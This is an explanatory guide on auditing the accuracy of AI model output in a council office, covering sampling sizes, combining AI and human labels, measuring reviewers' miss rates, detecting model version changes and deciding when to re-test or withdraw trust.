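If a share p of claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 59, this is 4.8%. Finding no errors in 59 claims therefore supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 claims without an error.

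These numbers assume a very large pool of claims. With only 300 copied figures, the auditor could rule out an error rate of 1% or more by checking 189 and finding no errors, because each check leaves fewer unchecked figures that could be wrong.

He needs a clean sample for each subtask. If he drew 59 of the 600 unchecked claims in proportion to the size of each subtask, he would get about 30 copied figures, 18 recalled facts and 12 calculations. Finding no errors in 12 calculations would rule out only error rates above 22%.

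An auditor who requires a sample with no errors will also reject a lot of good work. If 2% of copied figures are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error 70% of the time, even though the true rate is well under the 5% limit. The auditor can decide beforehand to allow one error, but then needs 93 claims to support the same limit. Adding claims only after seeing an error would break the 95% guarantee.

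ISA 530, the international auditing standard on sampling, sets no fixed sample size, but it requires the auditor to decide beforehand what error rate is tolerable and to give every item in the population a chance of selection. If the auditor can't test a selected item, perhaps because the source is missing from the file, and no other test is suitable, they must count it as an error. They must also investigate the cause of each error. They may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare cases, and only with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest of the population.

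These rules would stop an auditor from quietly replacing a claim he can't trace with an easier one. They matter because an untraceable citation is more likely than most to be invented.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Checking citations by hand is slow, and an AI checker can label thousands of them in minutes, with mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones. A person labels a random sample that the AI has also labelled, and uses it to measure how far off the AI is on average:

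estimated error rate = AI's rate on the large set + (human rate − AI's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose the office has 2,100 old citations and a person checks 100 of them. The AI marks 22% of the other 2,000 as wrong. The person finds 28 wrong citations in the sample. The AI marked 20 of the same 100 as wrong, because it missed ten of the 28 and wrongly flagged two others. Its rate on the sample is eight points too low, so the corrected estimate is 22% plus 8 points, or 30%.

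The 95% margin depends on how much the AI's mistakes vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (AI label − human label) ÷ n + variance of AI labels ÷ N)

Here n is 100 and N is 2,000, so the margin of error is 6.9 points either way. The 100 human labels alone would give 28%, plus or minus 8.8 points. Adding the AI labels makes the estimate as precise as about 165 human checks would, which is useful but far short of the precision of 2,100 human checks.

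A poor AI checker makes this formula worse than ignoring the AI. If the checker flagged 22% of citations at random, the margin would grow to about 12 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by multiplying every AI label by a weight that a program chooses from the data. A weight of zero ignores the AI, and a weight of one gives the original formula. *PPI++* reports that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. In the example, a weight of 0.7 would cut the margin to about 6.5 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the AI's labels are biased.

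The method works only if the human sample is random, the human labels are right, and nobody has tuned the AI checker on the same 100 citations. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator". The method corrects only the overall rate, so the auditor still doesn't know which of the 2,000 citations are wrong.

He also can't assume that a correction worked out on citations will hold for recalled facts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a related problem with 13 AI judges, models that state the probability that an answer is right. They fitted a correction to each judge's probabilities in one domain and applied it in another, in 1,176 combinations across eight domains. The difference in accuracy between the two domains, a natural warning sign, was only weakly related to whether the correction failed,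 and with answers from another model the relation almost disappeared.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a formal test that can prove a borrowed correction has failed. The test needs 1,266 labelled items per domain to reduce each of its error margins to five points. In simulations, it detected none of the failures with 256 labels and 13% of them with 1,024.

Some audits need far fewer than 1,266 labels. The test needs that many because it uses a very cautious formula that covers six possible corrections at once. Estimating one error rate to within five points takes at most 385 labels.

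The study suggests a less laborious option, labeling 16 items in the new domain and fitting a fresh correction to them. This made the probabilities worse in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for corrections borrowed from another domain. That comparison overstates the benefit of fresh labels, because the fresh correction also used a simpler, less flexible method, which accounts for part of the gain. When a correction made with the simple method was borrowed from another domain, it made the probabilities worse in 13% of cases. Fresh labels are still the safer choice, though with so few judges and domains the difference between 9% and 13% could easily be chance, and most of the judges were small models.

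### Measuring the people who check

So far the auditor has assumed that whoever checks a claim gets it right. He can test this by planting errors. He changes 20 correct claims in draft briefings, for instance by swapping two digits or citing a study for something it didn't find, and sends the drafts for review as usual. If reviewers find 16 of the 20, their miss rate is 20%. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval runs from 8% to 42%, so this result is consistent with the 10% miss rate the analyst assumed when planning her checks.

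The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, and he needs enough of each kind to see whether reviewers catch wrong digits but overlook misreported findings. He also lists every change and reverses them all before a briefing leaves the office.

The other way needs no planting. Two people review the same claims without conferring. One finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The person who found ten caught eight of the 12 that the colleague had found, or two thirds. If that is also the share of all errors this person catches, the total is 10 ÷ (2/3), or 15:

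estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors, so about one is still undetected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers worked independently, that everything they flagged was an error, and that no error was much harder to find than another. The last assumption is usually false. Suppose there are ten obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer would find ten errors on average, with 6.6 in common, and the formula would estimate a total of about 15 errors instead of 30. The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum. It also leaves out errors that neither reviewer could have found, such as a missing amendment that nobody in the office has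 heard of.

People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of copied figures face a similar situation, since at a 2% error rate they will confirm about 50 figures for every mistake they see. The experiment's miss rates don't carry over to a briefing, though, because searching a picture isn't the same as comparing a claim with a source.

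This affects how many errors the auditor should plant at a time. If he put 20 errors among 40 claims, reviewers would soon notice and become more alert than usual, and he would overestimate how many real errors they normally catch. Spreading the same 20 over several months of briefings gives a more accurate estimate.

The auditor's miss rate matters just as much. If he misses 20% of errors, his estimate of 45 errors should rise to about 56. Finding no errors in 59 claims would then put the upper limit on the error rate at 6.2% instead of 5%.

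### What changes when a model is updated

A sample describes the model as it was when it wrote the sampled claims. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave an early demonstration of how soon that description can go out of date. They put the same questions, including 1,000 on whether a number was prime, to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. More recently, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. Each version was given the same two prompts, one asking for a grade directly and the other asking the model to work through a list of questions about the passage.

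| Update | Task | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March to June 2023 | Prime numbers | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading passages directly | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading passages by a list of questions | 39.0% | 45.1% |

GPT-4 lost less mathematical ability than the fall in its score suggests. In March the model reasoned step by step, as the prompt told it to. In June it mostly answered only yes or no, and it called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%. On a test of only composite numbers, it would have scored nearly 100%. A re-test can therefore mislead if its questions don't resemble the office's own work.

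For GPT-5 Mini, the same update made direct grading much worse but improved grading with the list of questions. An office that had tested only the list would have missed the decline in direct grading. Yu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment three times with Google's models and got almost identical scores each time, so random variation is unlikely to explain changes of this size.

An update can also raise a model's average accuracy and still break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates that each improved the average accuracy of a fairly small open model. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth named the howler monkey instead. They looked for signals that would identify the broken answers in advance. On one large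 set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a broken answer as riskier than another answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other signals worked better for some tasks and updates, but none worked for all of them. The auditor therefore can't replace the re-test with a check of only the answers the new model seems unsure of.

He can learn more by giving both versions the same claims and comparing their answers one by one, though some differences will not come from the model change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the 2023 ChatGPT study found that a single version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Two or three changed answers out of 50 could therefore be the same kind of variation.

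### Updates and people's expectations

A better model can lead to worse decisions if its users have learned where the old one went wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned four cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Someone who always accepted would break even, so workers could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

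Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The teams earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they earned less than teams whose Marvin had not improved, because people kept trusting it where it had become unreliable.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. The analyst can calculate it from claims she has put to both versions. If the old version got 43 of 50 recalled facts right and the new one gets 40 of those 43 right, the score is 93%. If the new version also gets five of the other seven right, its accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. The overall rate she recorded for the old version would then slightly understate the new one's accuracy, but anything she had learned about which facts were safe would be wrong in three cases.

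### Changes that nobody announces

The office can re-test after an update only if it knows about it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI companies publish about changes to their models. All nine offer version names of some kind, but only two publish a list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence for it.

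People who pay for access through an API, the interface that programs use, can often request a dated version of a model and keep using it until the company retires it, but chatbot users usually can't. Even with a dated version, the company can change the hidden instructions, safety filters or search tool around the model without changing the model itself.

Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers tested whether the averages had shifted by more than the usual amount. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. At the prices they used, monitoring one service costs about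 14 cents a year. But fewer than a quarter of the services they surveyed provide these probabilities, and the method detects only that something changed, so the office would still have to test whether its own claims had become less accurate.

### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for companies: a measurable change in what the model can do, a drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and a change to any component around the model. An office can adapt these to what it can observe.

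| What changed | Example in the council's office | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier announces an update, or the version name changes | Every subtask |
| Prompt | The analyst rewrites the standard instructions | Every subtask |
| Tools | The assistant gains web search | Recalled facts and citations |
| Sources | The annual report has a new layout | Copied figures and the calculations that use them |
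| Kind of question | The council asks about health as well as housing | Citations and recalled facts on health |
| Nothing anyone knows of | Errors cluster in routine checks | The subtask with the errors |

The last three rows matter even if the model stays the same, because a reliability rate holds only under the conditions in which someone measured it.

For a subtask with 98% reliability, such as copying figures, the analyst could test 20 claims after each update and raise an alarm if two or more are wrong. If accuracy is still 98%, the chance of a false alarm is:

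1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 6%

If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the same formula gives a 61% chance of an alarm, so she would miss this fivefold increase in errors about four times in ten. She would miss it less often with a larger sample.

| Rule | False alarm if accuracy is still 98% | Alarm if accuracy has fallen to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Test 20, alarm at 2 errors | 6% | 61% |
| The same, but after exactly 1 error test 20 more, and alarm at 2 errors among those | 8% | 77% |
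| Test 50, alarm at 3 errors | 8% | 89% |
| Test 60, alarm at 4 errors | 3% | 86% |

At three minutes per figure, testing 20 figures takes an hour and testing 60 takes three hours. The rule with a possible extra 20 is a good use of her time, because if nothing has changed she will test about 25 figures on average.

She can't use the same cut-off for citations, because 20 of them would contain five or six errors even without a change. If she raised the alarm at nine or more errors, she would have false alarms about 8% of the time but would detect a fall in accuracy from 72% to 64% only 27% of the time. For citations, it makes more sense to keep checking every important one than to rely on a small test to show when checking has become necessary.

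Testing more subtasks also makes a false alarm more likely. If she tests four after each update and each test has a 6% false alarm rate, 22% of harmless updates will cause at least one. The 98% is also an estimate, based on 50 checks. If the old version's true rate was 95%, the test of 20 would give a false alarm 26% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to test more claims, and to check every important claim of that kind in the meantime.

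A running chart works better for gradual or unannounced changes, and an office can use one alongside tests after known updates. Suppose the analyst checks ten random copied figures a week and raises the alarm whenever an error comes within ten checks of the previous one. At 98% accuracy, this produces a false alarm about once in 323 checks, or every 32 weeks. If accuracy falls to 90%, she will notice after about 25 checks on average, or two and a half weeks. That is slow for an update she already knew about, since she could have run a test the same day.

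Some of the test claims should change over time. She needs some fixed ones to compare versions, but if she keeps adjusting the prompt until those come out right, she will no longer learn much from the test about her other work. Abraham and Bucknall see a similar danger in public tests, where companies could optimise for the fixed questions while performance drifts elsewhere, and they suggest rotating the questions. Using ten old claims and ten new ones would let her compare versions and also check how the prompt handles claims it wasn't adjusted for.

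In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) proposes that organisations write down how a model may behave, test it separately for each kind of risk, and block an update until it passes. If the council uses dated versions, it can do this by running the new one beside the old one for a week. If the supplier switches the model behind a chatbot overnight, the office can't block the update and can only treat every subtask as untested until someone has run the checks.

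### Discounting old results and withdrawing trust

After a model update, the analyst can keep the old record but count it as fewer answers, as she did when pooling related subtasks. Suppose the old version got 36 of 50 citations right, and she counts that as ten answers, 7.2 of them right. The new version then gets 12 of 20 right. Her estimate of the new version's accuracy is (12 + 7.2) ÷ (20 + 10), or 64%. If she had counted the old record at full weight, the estimate would be 69%.

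She has to judge how much weight to keep by how similar the two versions are. Given how far GPT-5 Mini's grades moved under an unchanged prompt, a fifth may be too much for a new generation of model. A correction to the web search tool gives her no reason to discount the record for calculations. To allow for slow, unannounced changes, she can multiply all the old counts by 0.9 every month, which halves the weight of a result in about six and a half months. Once further tests have confirmed an alarm, she should drop all the old results for that subtask.

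Withdrawing trust means the office stops accepting unchecked claims of one kind from one version of the model. It shouldn't cover everything the model does, because a fault in calculations is weak evidence about citations. The office should tell the people who use the model first, on the same day, which subtask and version are affected and what to do instead, for example, "From today, redo every calculation in a spreadsheet."

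The model may have become faulty at any time since it last passed a test, so the auditor searches the log for unchecked claims of that kind made since that test and has someone recheck those that support a conclusion. If a decisive claim turns out to be wrong, whoever received the briefing should get the corrected figure and be told whether the recommendation still stands. A councillor who voted on a cost of £3,000 per home needs to know if it was really £3,500, but doesn't need a notice about a helpline figure that nobody used.

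The office should also report the fault to the supplier, with examples, since other customers probably have the same problem. The notice to staff should include what would restore trust, such as no errors in 59 calculations by the corrected version. Otherwise people may keep redoing correct work long after the supplier has fixed the fault, or gradually go back to accepting everything without anyone deciding that they could.
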